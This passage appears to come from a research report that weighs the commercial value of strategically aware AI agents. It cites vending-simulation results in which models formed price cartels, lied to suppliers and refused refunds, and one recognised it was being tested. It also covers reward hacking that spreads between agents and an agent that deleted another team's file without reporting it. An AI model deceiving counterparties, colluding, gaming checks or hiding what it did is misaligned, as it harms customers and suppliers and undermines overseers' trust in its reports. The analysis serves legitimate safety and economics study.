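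Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model in this series to seriously worry Andon Labs. According to the fan site Claude World, it persuaded three rival models to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, although it had been buying from competitors, and got a 40 per cent price cut. Andon Labs found similar conduct in Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, including lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

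Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, still joined price cartels, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes ordinary bad management, so the drop is not good evidence that honesty reduces earnings. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty, refused to lower its prices when sales stopped, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run.

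Part of the loss may still have come from Opus 4.8's better behaviour. Opus 4.7, which invented competing quotes, talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Andon Labs' figures don't show how much of the discount came from the invented quotes and how much from persistence.

Claude Fable 5 followed in June and returned to the earlier habits. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes it planning to supply a competitor's stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This is about as clear a case of strategic awareness, in Carlsmith's sense, as this setting allows. The model had worked out that controlling another business's supplies would let it dictate that business's prices, and it used the idea in a plan. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices, and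 it finished last.

### The July round

In July, Andon Labs put Claude Opus 5 in the Arena with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, adds that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the new price, and Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but the management never intervened.

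Breaking such an agreement may gain very little, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90 customers a day buy from whichever of three machines is cheapest and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each machine sells 30 drinks at a profit of 65 cents and makes $19.50 a day. A machine that drops to $2.14 while the others hold sells all 90 and makes $57.60, a gain of $38.10. If the others match it the next day, each makes $19.20. But if further undercutting drives the price down to $1.60, each makes only $3 a day, and the machine that broke the agreement loses its whole gain by the third day at that price.

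The Japanese site TechFeed gives Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, so Sol, which had proposed the price floor and then undercut it, won the round narrowly. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports instead that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but Andon Labs' own leaderboard lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone.

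### Does ruthlessness track profit?

Later models are harder to divide into honest losers and dishonest winners. In September, Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol from OpenAI and Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's AI company. GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games and averaged $10,530, against $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. None of the three colluded, but Andon Labs reports in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that all of them lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had deliberately made the number up.

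The table compares models by their average balance after a year of running a machine alone. The examples of conduct are from both the solo runs and the Arena.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
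| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Joined cartels; invented quotes; refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Formed cartels; lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices; paid refunds; joined some cartels |

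GPT-6 Astra earned the most in this table without ever lying, and GPT-5.5 earned the least despite mostly behaving well. Small differences mean little, because each average covers only five or six runs and Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 for Opus 5's figure. A model's balance also depends on its competition. GPT-5.5 earned less than Opus 4.7 when each ran a machine alone but more when they competed in the Arena, where GPT-5.5 refunded every customer who asked and Opus 4.7 refunded none.

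A single lie can save money. In one run, Opus 5.5 was buying soda at $1.35 and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and been refused. The new supplier matched the false price, which saved Opus 5.5 about a quarter of the cost of each can. Refusing a refund also saves money immediately. Since these tactics save money when they work, the lack of a pattern across models probably means that other abilities affect the final balance more. Andon Labs attributes the best results to working steadily throughout the year and getting good purchase prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers.

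The simulation's conditions are also unusually favourable to cheating. The model's instructions reward only money, its suppliers believe invented quotes, the management ignores complaints, and the business ends after a year, so a bad reputation has little time to do harm. A competition authority could investigate a real firm whose agent fixed prices. If dishonest models don't reliably earn more than honest ones under these conditions, the commercial case for ruthlessness is weak, at least at models' current level of ability.

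The case for understanding other people is much stronger. Opus 4.8 lost thousands of dollars because it did not recognise that some suppliers were frauds. A model that spotted them would have earned more without deceiving anybody. Customers can therefore have good reason to pay for an agent that knows how cheats operate, even if they would be appalled to find it cheating others.

An agent's understanding of its own situation may even reduce what it earns. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in November by the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending-machine simulation it was in and remembered the paper describing it. The model took a supplier's collapse for a trap and customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid about 40 per cent more than it needed to for the same goods. It came twelfth with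 $9,628, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with $16,484. Andon Labs considered the model's caution only part of the reason for its poor result, but a buyer would have gained nothing here from the model's awareness that it was an AI being tested.

### What the money buys

An agent's higher earnings only benefit its owner if they exceed the extra cost of running it. GPT-6 Astra finished $1,087 ahead of GPT-6 Sol, but Andon Labs paid $810 in fees for each simulated year with Astra and $104 with Sol. After fees, Astra's lead shrinks to $381. In the buyer's comparison, the extra fees bring C to about two-thirds of V before any spending on supervision.

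Even the best model also earns far less than the task allows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 a year. Gemini 4 Carbon made about a quarter of that. An owner would therefore probably gain more from an agent that manages the whole business better than from one that is slightly better at outwitting its competitors.

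Real businesses run by AI agents have so far struggled with the more basic problem of finding customers. In late 2026 Andon Labs had three models start five companies each with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each company had $1,000 and that the rules forbade unsolicited sales messages. Every company lost money. According to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Anthropic's model made eleven sales and lost an average of about $203 per company. OpenAI's sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent so little. Three days is too short to reveal much about strategy, but the ranking shows that a higher balance is not proof of a better strategist.

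### When rivals use the same software

Petrol stations provide evidence from real customers over a much longer period. In Germany, software that sets fuel prices automatically became widely available around 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins changed at stations that adopted it. Stations didn't announce that they had adopted the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to rivals.

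Margins rose by about 9 per cent on average at stations that adopted the software, but only at those with competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when only one adopted it, but rose by 28 per cent when both did. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

In Project Deal, the stronger model benefited its owner when the other side lacked it, but the advantage nearly vanished when both had it. At the petrol stations, the gain appeared only when both had the software. The results differ because a buyer and a seller are dividing one sum of money, so each gains what the other loses, while two petrol stations can both gain at the expense of drivers. The incentive to buy the software is especially hard for petrol stations to resist, because they profit together and the drivers who lose have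 no part in choosing it.

Sellers don't need an AI that understands institutions or power to keep prices above the competitive level. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs set prices by trial and error and could not communicate, yet they learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a rival that cut its price, then gradually return to the high price. They did this using a record of past prices and profits, whereas a human manager would probably have thought about what the rival wanted and feared.

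This is a problem for the usefulness argument, which assumes that success against rivals requires some understanding of them. Pricing suits simple programs, because the same decision recurs thousands of times and the result is a single number. A takeover battle or a dispute with a regulator offers far less practice, and nobody has measured what strategic awareness is worth there.

### Separating awareness from ability

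None of the comparisons between AI models separates strategic awareness from the models' other differences. Opus 4.5 beats Haiku 4.5 at negotiation, but it is also better at writing, arithmetic and remembering earlier agreements. Any of these could account for its $2.68 advantage as a seller. The vending simulations vary even more at once, since each new model differs from the last in ability, training and behaviour under pressure. The evidence so far supports a positive V for stronger models, but how much of that comes from strategic awareness is unknown.

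A better experiment would compare two altered copies of one model. The developer would try to remove the first copy's ability to reason about other people's interests and sources of power, much as Anthropic tried to weaken the hacking skills of Opus 4.7. It would remove a similar amount of unrelated knowledge from the second copy, to control for any general damage from the training. Both copies would have to score equally well on jobs that involve no opponent, such as forecasting demand and keeping accounts. Otherwise, the comparison would have the same flaw as the one between Opus and Haiku.

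The researchers would next assign the copies at random to buyers and sellers, in every combination, and have them trade repeatedly so that reputations could form. They would record each owner's profit, along with the number of deals and the losses to customers and suppliers, to show how much of the gain came at others' expense. Half of the agents should have firm instructions to be honest, so that the experiment can separate the value of understanding an opponent from the value of lying to one, which the vending results don't distinguish.

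Another pair of copies could be used to test whether self-knowledge affects earnings. One copy would lose its understanding of its overseers and its own off switch but keep its understanding of suppliers. If it earned as much as the other copy, developers could leave out one of the more dangerous kinds of awareness without reducing their customers' earnings, provided that training can really remove it without damaging the rest of the model's understanding.

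To detect an effect half the size of the one in Project Deal with the same precision, the trial would need about four times as many deals, or a little over 3,000. That is a modest number for AI agents. It would be harder to show that the altered copy lacked the understanding and had not merely learned to stop mentioning it.

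## Could narrower systems do the same work for less?

If buyers could get the same results from narrower systems, V would be close to zero, and the higher earnings of stronger agents would do little to support the incentives premise.

### Services instead of agents

The fullest case for such alternatives comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler argues that people value an AI for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient or disarming an opponent, and that none of these jobs needs every skill an AI could have. In his view, economic and military competition creates demand for these jobs but doesn't in itself require an agent with open-ended goals. Because customers will also need new services over time, he proposes making the development of AI services an automated service too. He calls the whole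 collection "comprehensive AI services" and argues that it could do anything a single general agent could.

Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. A customer describes a product in ordinary language, and one component turns the description into a technical specification. Others generate candidate designs, simulate them and score them, and a shared library keeps the good ones for later projects. He points out that an all-purpose agent would have to do all of this too, but hidden from view. He also expects competition to keep the components narrow, because using computing power on anything outside its task makes a component less efficient.

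That argument works best when the task has nothing to do with people. A component that checks the strength of a wing gains nothing from modelling politicians. But a service that plans lobbying campaigns has to model them, so the same competition would favour the component that does it best.

Drexler argues that limiting an AI service's task doesn't require limiting its knowledge. A translation service, for example, could safely draw on extensive knowledge of the world. He expects the need for speed to push people into letting machines launch defensive missiles or trade shares. Leaders have more time to settle a long-term strategy, he argues, so they can make the decision themselves and have an AI propose options. He reasons that an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. But such an adviser needs the same understanding of rivals and power as an agent that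 made the decisions itself, so Drexler's customers could keep every important decision and still be paying for that understanding.

The agents that Drexler says offer "no compelling value" are also more extreme than the incentives premise requires, because they modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals in the world. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments are about self-improving or unbounded agents, and an APS system doesn't have to be either.

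### A chief executive built from parts

Carlsmith gives his own example of specialised systems doing a strategic job, in which a company wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, and another predicts how each would affect long-term earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical. A fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems. None of the four has to be trying to increase the company's earnings.

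The supermarket chain could use this arrangement to buy its packaging. The generator produces thousands of plans, including one to buy the region's only paper mill. The forecaster predicts that this plan would raise earnings, because rivals would have to buy their cartons from the chain at whatever price it set. The legal checker predicts that the judges would accept the purchase if the chain promised to keep supplying all the mill's customers. The fourth system then assigns the financing to one program and the talks with the mill's owner to another.

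The arrangement has identified a source of power over the chain's rivals and set out to acquire it. As a whole, it plans with strategic awareness, although no single part does. The forecaster represents what control of the mill would bring but doesn't plan, while the generator produces plans but may be unable to evaluate them. Carlsmith stresses that this is no accident, because the company built the system to plan.

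Building the system from parts still has advantages. A person can take over one of the jobs, such as the legal check, and engineers can test the forecaster separately. They could also try to keep information about the system's own off switch out of the forecaster, which doesn't need it to predict carton prices. But a person's involvement makes little difference, Carlsmith adds, unless it really constrains what the whole system does, so having a manager who approves every plan would not help.

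Specialisation also has commercial disadvantages. Carlsmith borrows Garfinkel's example of the iPhone, whose camera and torch are worse than the best separate ones, but which people carry because one device is more convenient than several. Similarly, a factory that changes its product may have to replace its specialised robots, and one assistant who handles email, scheduling and travel is easier to work with than three who each handle one. Good coordination would reduce these problems, but Carlsmith points out that a well-coordinated set of specialists can act like a general agent.

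### Prediction without action

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that AI tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He argues that an AI's ability comes mainly from training to predict existing text, which took 99.9 per cent of the computing power for a chatbot like GPT-3.5. Training on that scale would be impossible if the model had to act and wait for a result at every step. A light layer of further training turned this predictor, which Barak calls an "intelligence forklift", into a chatbot, and a similar layer could turn it into an agent that trades shares.

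Developers have since added much more training by trial and error, so the 99.9 per cent figure describes an earlier generation of systems. If the general picture still holds, a developer could put a different layer on the same predictor and sell a capable tool. Kokotajlo replied that such a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition pushes people to do it. Both could be right, in which case the predictor would hold most of the understanding of institutions and power, and the cheap layer would determine whether a product used that understanding to plan. Strong sales of tools would therefore do little to keep strategically aware agents off the market.

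*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting AI to prediction. Its "Scientist AI" would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. Training would reward good explanations regardless of their effect on the world. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the system could answer as though it didn't exist.

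They foresee three main uses. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments, which would be valuable to a drug company, for instance. AI developers could use it to help build more advanced systems safely. It could also serve as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. The guardrail would sell best where agents were common, and it might increase demand for agents by reducing L, so its success wouldn't mean that customers were turning away from them.

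A Scientist AI would leave customers to finish the work themselves. It could estimate how likely a supplier was to accept an offer, but it wouldn't send the offer or deal with the reply. The proposal also includes withholding predictions that would influence the world in unethical ways, such as by swaying an election, so some customers, including campaign managers, might get no answer.

Its understanding of people would be broad, however, because Bengio and colleagues want it to understand deceptive agents well enough to predict what they will do. A customer might therefore use it as the forecaster in Carlsmith's automated company, alongside a simple program that generated plans and carried out the most promising ones. The developer would need contracts or technical controls to prevent this, because an accurate forecast is as useful to an agent as to a person.

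### Strategic awareness that nobody ordered

Under all these proposals, the developer decides how much a system understands. By Carlsmith's argument from available techniques, limiting that understanding may be expensive, because the cheapest method may be to train one system with a broad picture of the world and adapt it to each job. This method is most attractive for jobs with little training data. Nobody has thousands of comparable examples of designing a good railway system or running a company well, so a developer may need a system that can learn new jobs from very few examples.

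Developers usually train models on huge collections of internet text, which Carlsmith considers badly suited to limiting what a model understands about its strategic situation. Internet text includes reports of takeovers, court judgments and histories of coups. A model will predict this text better if it represents who has power over whom and what they can do with it. A customer who only wants help with invoices still gets a model with that understanding.

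Choosing the text more carefully might not be enough. Carlsmith's third route, in which strategic awareness is a by-product of sophistication, includes the possibility that a capable system will infer what its developer left out. For example, a model that had never read about business strategy might still work out from contracts and accounts how much it was worth to control a supplier. Carlsmith also thinks that the more useful planning is, the more likely it is to develop unintentionally, because heavy optimisation tends to produce whatever kinds of thinking improve performance.

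### Specialists and small models

The financial-data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a specialist finance model, in 2023 after training it on roughly half financial and half general text. Later that year, researchers found that OpenAI's general model, GPT-4, did better on most of the financial tasks they tried. The comparison shows how quickly a specialist model can lose its advantage when another company spends more on a general one. It doesn't show that the specialised text was worthless, because GPT-4 almost certainly used far more computing power. BloombergGPT also wasn't narrowed in this report's sense, since half of its text was general and financial news is full of information about power.

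The case for cheap specialists has improved since then. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia argue that agents waste money by using large models for everything. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Much of an agent's work is repetitive, such as filling in a form or calling another program in a fixed format. A small model trained for that format may be more reliable than a large one that occasionally departs from it. At the time, an 8-billion-parameter model from the software company Salesforce outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. According to the paper, a 7-billion-parameter model costs between a tenth and a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion.

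They also estimated how many of the large-model calls in three open-source agents a specialised small model could handle. Their estimates were 40 per cent for Open Operator, which automates workflows, 60 per cent for MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, and 70 per cent for Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These are judgements about each agent's design, and they didn't test them by replacing the models. If r is the share of calls that moves to a model k times cheaper, and every call originally cost the same, the new bill as a fraction of the old one is

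1 − r + r/k

In MetaGPT, a small model could handle 60 per cent of the calls (r = 0.6). Moving those calls to a small model would cut the bill to 46 per cent of its old level if the small model is 10 times cheaper (k = 10), and to 42 per cent if it is 30 times cheaper (k = 30). Even a free small model couldn't bring the bill below 40 per cent, because the other calls still need the large model.

The remaining calls are the most likely to involve strategic awareness. In MetaGPT they include adaptive planning and decisions about a program's overall structure. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning and safety-critical judgement. A company could therefore cut its bill by more than half and still leave the planning to a model with a broad understanding of the world.

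Small models can have that understanding too. Developers often train them on broad text or on the output of larger models, and a chatbot that runs on a laptop can explain what it would do with more computing power. A cheaper model is also not always less manipulative. In the vending-machine simulations, GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, while the far more expensive GPT-6 Astra never lied.

Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised model may be harder to keep busy. A large model can handle everyone's requests, while a model that only reads carton invoices may be idle for most of the day. If the specialised model is 10 times cheaper per request when both run at full capacity, it loses that advantage when it is busy only a tenth of the time and the large model is still at capacity. Belcak and colleagues consider the question unsettled and expect better scheduling software to help.

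### Removing what a model knows

A developer that wants a model with less understanding can filter the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8 per cent of the main training documents. A less strict version used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to readmit harmless documents.

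The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology and did about as well as before on tests of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training, but it took a larger share of the machine time, about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. Tice, Radmard and colleagues report in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) that a full training run for a model of this size takes about 20,000 chip-hours. Filtering therefore takes about a seventh as much chip time as training, though a developer could reuse the filtered text.

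In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology, by filtering individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It scored close to chance on medical exam questions, but its scores in biology and other subjects didn't noticeably fall. A stricter filter did make models somewhat worse at predicting biology papers, so removing a subject completely can also weaken a model in related subjects.

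Strategic understanding would probably be harder to remove than either subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as toxicity. *Position* (2026), a paper on how AI safety methods could help censors, says that keyword filters can remove specific facts but that abstract concepts require more sophisticated filters. The advantages of controlling a supplier come up in business news, court rulings, history and fiction, often without any distinctive keyword. A filter broad enough to catch these passages might also remove much of what a purchasing agent needs to know about ordinary suppliers.

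A model can also regain the missing knowledge while it is working. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information when it appeared in their input. A purchasing agent that reads company email would soon learn who approves its contracts and who can switch it off. This weakness could also have a commercial use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted customers access to a database of the sensitive material and withhold it from everyone else. One filtered model could then serve both groups.

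In the closest experiment to removing a model's understanding of its own situation, Tice and colleagues filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9 per cent of the main training text. They then asked the models to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable action in situations involving matters such as shutdown, deception and acquiring resources. Filtering reduced the share of unacceptable choices from 45 to 31 per cent. But keeping all the original text and adding about 1 per cent more, made up of invented documents in which AI systems behaved well, reduced it to 9 per cent. The additions lowered average scores on seven standard tests by at most 4 percentage points.

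The models were small and chose between written answers, so a capable agent with real money might respond differently to the same training. If the result does hold for such agents, developers could reduce L without making their models ignorant, and customers would have less reason to accept a narrowed system's limitations.

### When narrowing pays for itself

A developer pays for narrowing once but may benefit every time someone uses the result. Let F be the fixed cost, n the number of uses, and d the net benefit per use compared with a general model. Narrowing pays for itself when

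n > F / d

Drexler makes the same point about training in general. If N agents share what one training run produces, each has to cover only 1/N of the cost.

Suppose a general model costs 1 cent per call and a small, narrowed one costs 0.1 cents, the ratio least favourable to narrowing in Belcak and colleagues' range. One training run of 20,000 chip-hours costs $50,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. At a saving of 0.9 cents per call, the narrowed model breaks even after about 5.6 million calls. An app with a billion calls a year would reach that in two days, while a supermarket chain with a million would need more than five years.

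The developer may need more than one run to get the filter right. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with training data as potentially expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. If the developer needs ten runs, the break-even point rises to about 56 million calls.

Improvements in general models can also eliminate the saving before it has covered the cost. Take a company that makes 3 million calls a year. At constant prices, it would save $27,000 a year and recover its $50,000 investment in less than two years. But if better general models halve the price of a general call every year, while the narrowed model still costs 0.1 cents a call because nobody pays to retrain it, the savings are $27,000 in the first year, $12,000 in the second, $4,500 in the third and $750 in the fourth. After that the general model is cheaper,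 so the company saves a total of $44,250 and never recovers its investment.

Most of the saving in these examples comes from the model's size. A small general model might also cost 0.1 cents per call, in which case any benefit from narrowing would have to come from elsewhere. Suppose narrowing saves 0.05 cents per call in supervision and 0.03 cents in harm that the buyer would otherwise pay for, but makes the work worth 0.02 cents less. The net benefit is 0.06 cents per call, and the break-even point is about 83 million calls. If the lost value rises to 0.08 cents, the net benefit is zero and narrowing never breaks even.

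A developer that is about to train a model anyway can narrow it for much less. At the same assumed price, the 2,880 chip-hours of filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $7,200. But all the developer's customers would then get the narrowed model, including those who would have paid for the understanding it lacks. To serve those customers too, the developer would need a second training run, unless it could supply that understanding separately.

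Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with a little more training, is cheaper still. According to Belcak and colleagues, it takes a few hours of chip time for a small model and usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples. But it mainly changes what the model does, and Rathi and Radford note that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Fine-tuning could therefore train a purchasing agent never to suggest buying the paper mill, but the agent would probably still understand why the mill would be worth buying. An agent without that understanding might look exactly the same in everyday use, and a buyer who saw no difference would have little reason to pay for it.

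## How much independence do customers actually give AI agents?

A supermarket chain will notice if its purchasing agent orders 40,000 cartons in the wrong size, though it may never learn that the agent doesn't understand power. Mistakes like this order account for much of M, the cost of supervision in the buyer's comparison, and become more likely the longer an agent works unchecked.

### Why long jobs fail

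Suppose an agent gets each step of a job right with probability p, a mistake at any step ruins the job, and mistakes are independent of one another. The chance of completing n steps without a mistake is then

pⁿ

An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes a 10-step job 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-step job only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the 100-step job 90 per cent of the time. If p is the reliability per step, the longest job the agent completes at least half the time is roughly 0.69/(1 − p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99 per cent and about 690 at 99.9 per cent. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets the agent take on jobs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

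Until then, a buyer can split a long job into short stretches and have a person check each one. The table shows the average amount of work needed to get a 100-step job right, if the person finds every mistake and the agent redoes the stretch that contained it.

| Reliability per step | One check at the end | A check after every ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 273 steps, 2.7 checks | 111 steps, 11.1 checks |
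| 99.9% | 111 steps, 1.1 checks | 101 steps, 10.1 checks |

Each extra check saves about 20 steps of repeated work when an agent is 99 per cent reliable, but only about one when it is 99.9 per cent reliable. If a check costs as much as five steps, frequent checking is worthwhile only for the less reliable agent. Demand for short, supervised jobs should therefore fall as agents improve, even if customers' attitudes stay the same.

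The table doesn't include damage the agent does before somebody checks its work. If the chain can't cancel a wrong order, it will want a check before the order goes out, no matter how rare mistakes have become. The chain may also give a better agent more to do, and an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step but takes ten times as many steps makes the same total number of mistakes.

Real mistakes also tend to cluster. If an agent misunderstands one job in a hundred from the start and does the other 99 perfectly, it averages 99 per cent reliability per step, but 99 per cent of its jobs succeed, however long they are. An agent that corrects its own slips will also do better than the formula predicts.

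A firm whose agents share their work can't treat them as independent safeguards, because cheating can spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, which tested whether they copied each other's "reward hacking", or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

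### How often agents finish the job

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole jobs instead of single steps. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the professionals needed a median of 11.5 hours per project. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 per cent by July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2.

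That is very fast progress, but a client who gave Fable 5.2 ten such projects would get about four usable results and would have to check all ten to find them. Software can do some of the checking. Part of the improvement in July came from a second agent that acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the brief and sending faulty work back. But AI judges were poor substitutes for human judges. 新智元 reports that the AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

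Epoch AI ran a similar test on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Work that scores 65 per cent may be worth much less than 65 per cent of the full price, because somebody has to find out what is missing and supply it.

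### Agents that cheat

Cheating is harder to supervise than honest error, because successful cheating makes the job look finished. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

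GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models tested, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At these rates, a firm that ran 1,000 such jobs would expect Astra to cheat in 8 and Fable 5.2 in 41. Fable 5.2 might still be the better purchase if it finished many more jobs, but the firm would need to spend more on checking its work.

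These rates depend on the choice of scenarios, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what will happen in a particular company. The problem also appears in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, whose *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

Customers' complaints are more often about agents that do too much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labelled 43 per cent of them as overeagerness and only 6 per cent as reward hacking. About a fifth of the reports described harm that was costly to repair or worse. Nobody has verified the reports, and estimating how common such incidents are would require knowing how many jobs went well. Still, the reports suggest that many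 unhappy users wanted an agent that would stop sooner.

### What companies allow

The best evidence on the limits companies set comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or on trial. Of the 60 who answered the relevant question, 68 per cent said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent said it took fewer than five. If each step were 99 per cent reliable, an agent would succeed at least 90 per cent of the time within the first limit and at least 95 per cent within the second.

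Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the plan. Another agent investigates faults in a company's software and writes reports for engineers, but can't alter the software itself. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

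These limits hurt the companies less than the argument about human bottlenecks suggests. Two-thirds of the systems whose developers gave a figure could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewed teams said that agents working at that pace were still ten times as fast as people. Fifteen of the 20 could work in the background, some overnight. For a company replacing a process that takes a person several hours, fewer mistakes are worth the wait for approval.

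Pan and colleagues describe this as deliberately giving up capability for control. When practitioners ranked their priorities, 38 per cent put technical performance, which includes reliability, first, while 17 per cent chose compliance and 3 per cent governance. So most companies seem to have limited their agents because the agents made mistakes, and only a minority because of rules. If that's right, many of the limits could disappear as reliability improves. Pan and colleagues are less sure, and think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice.

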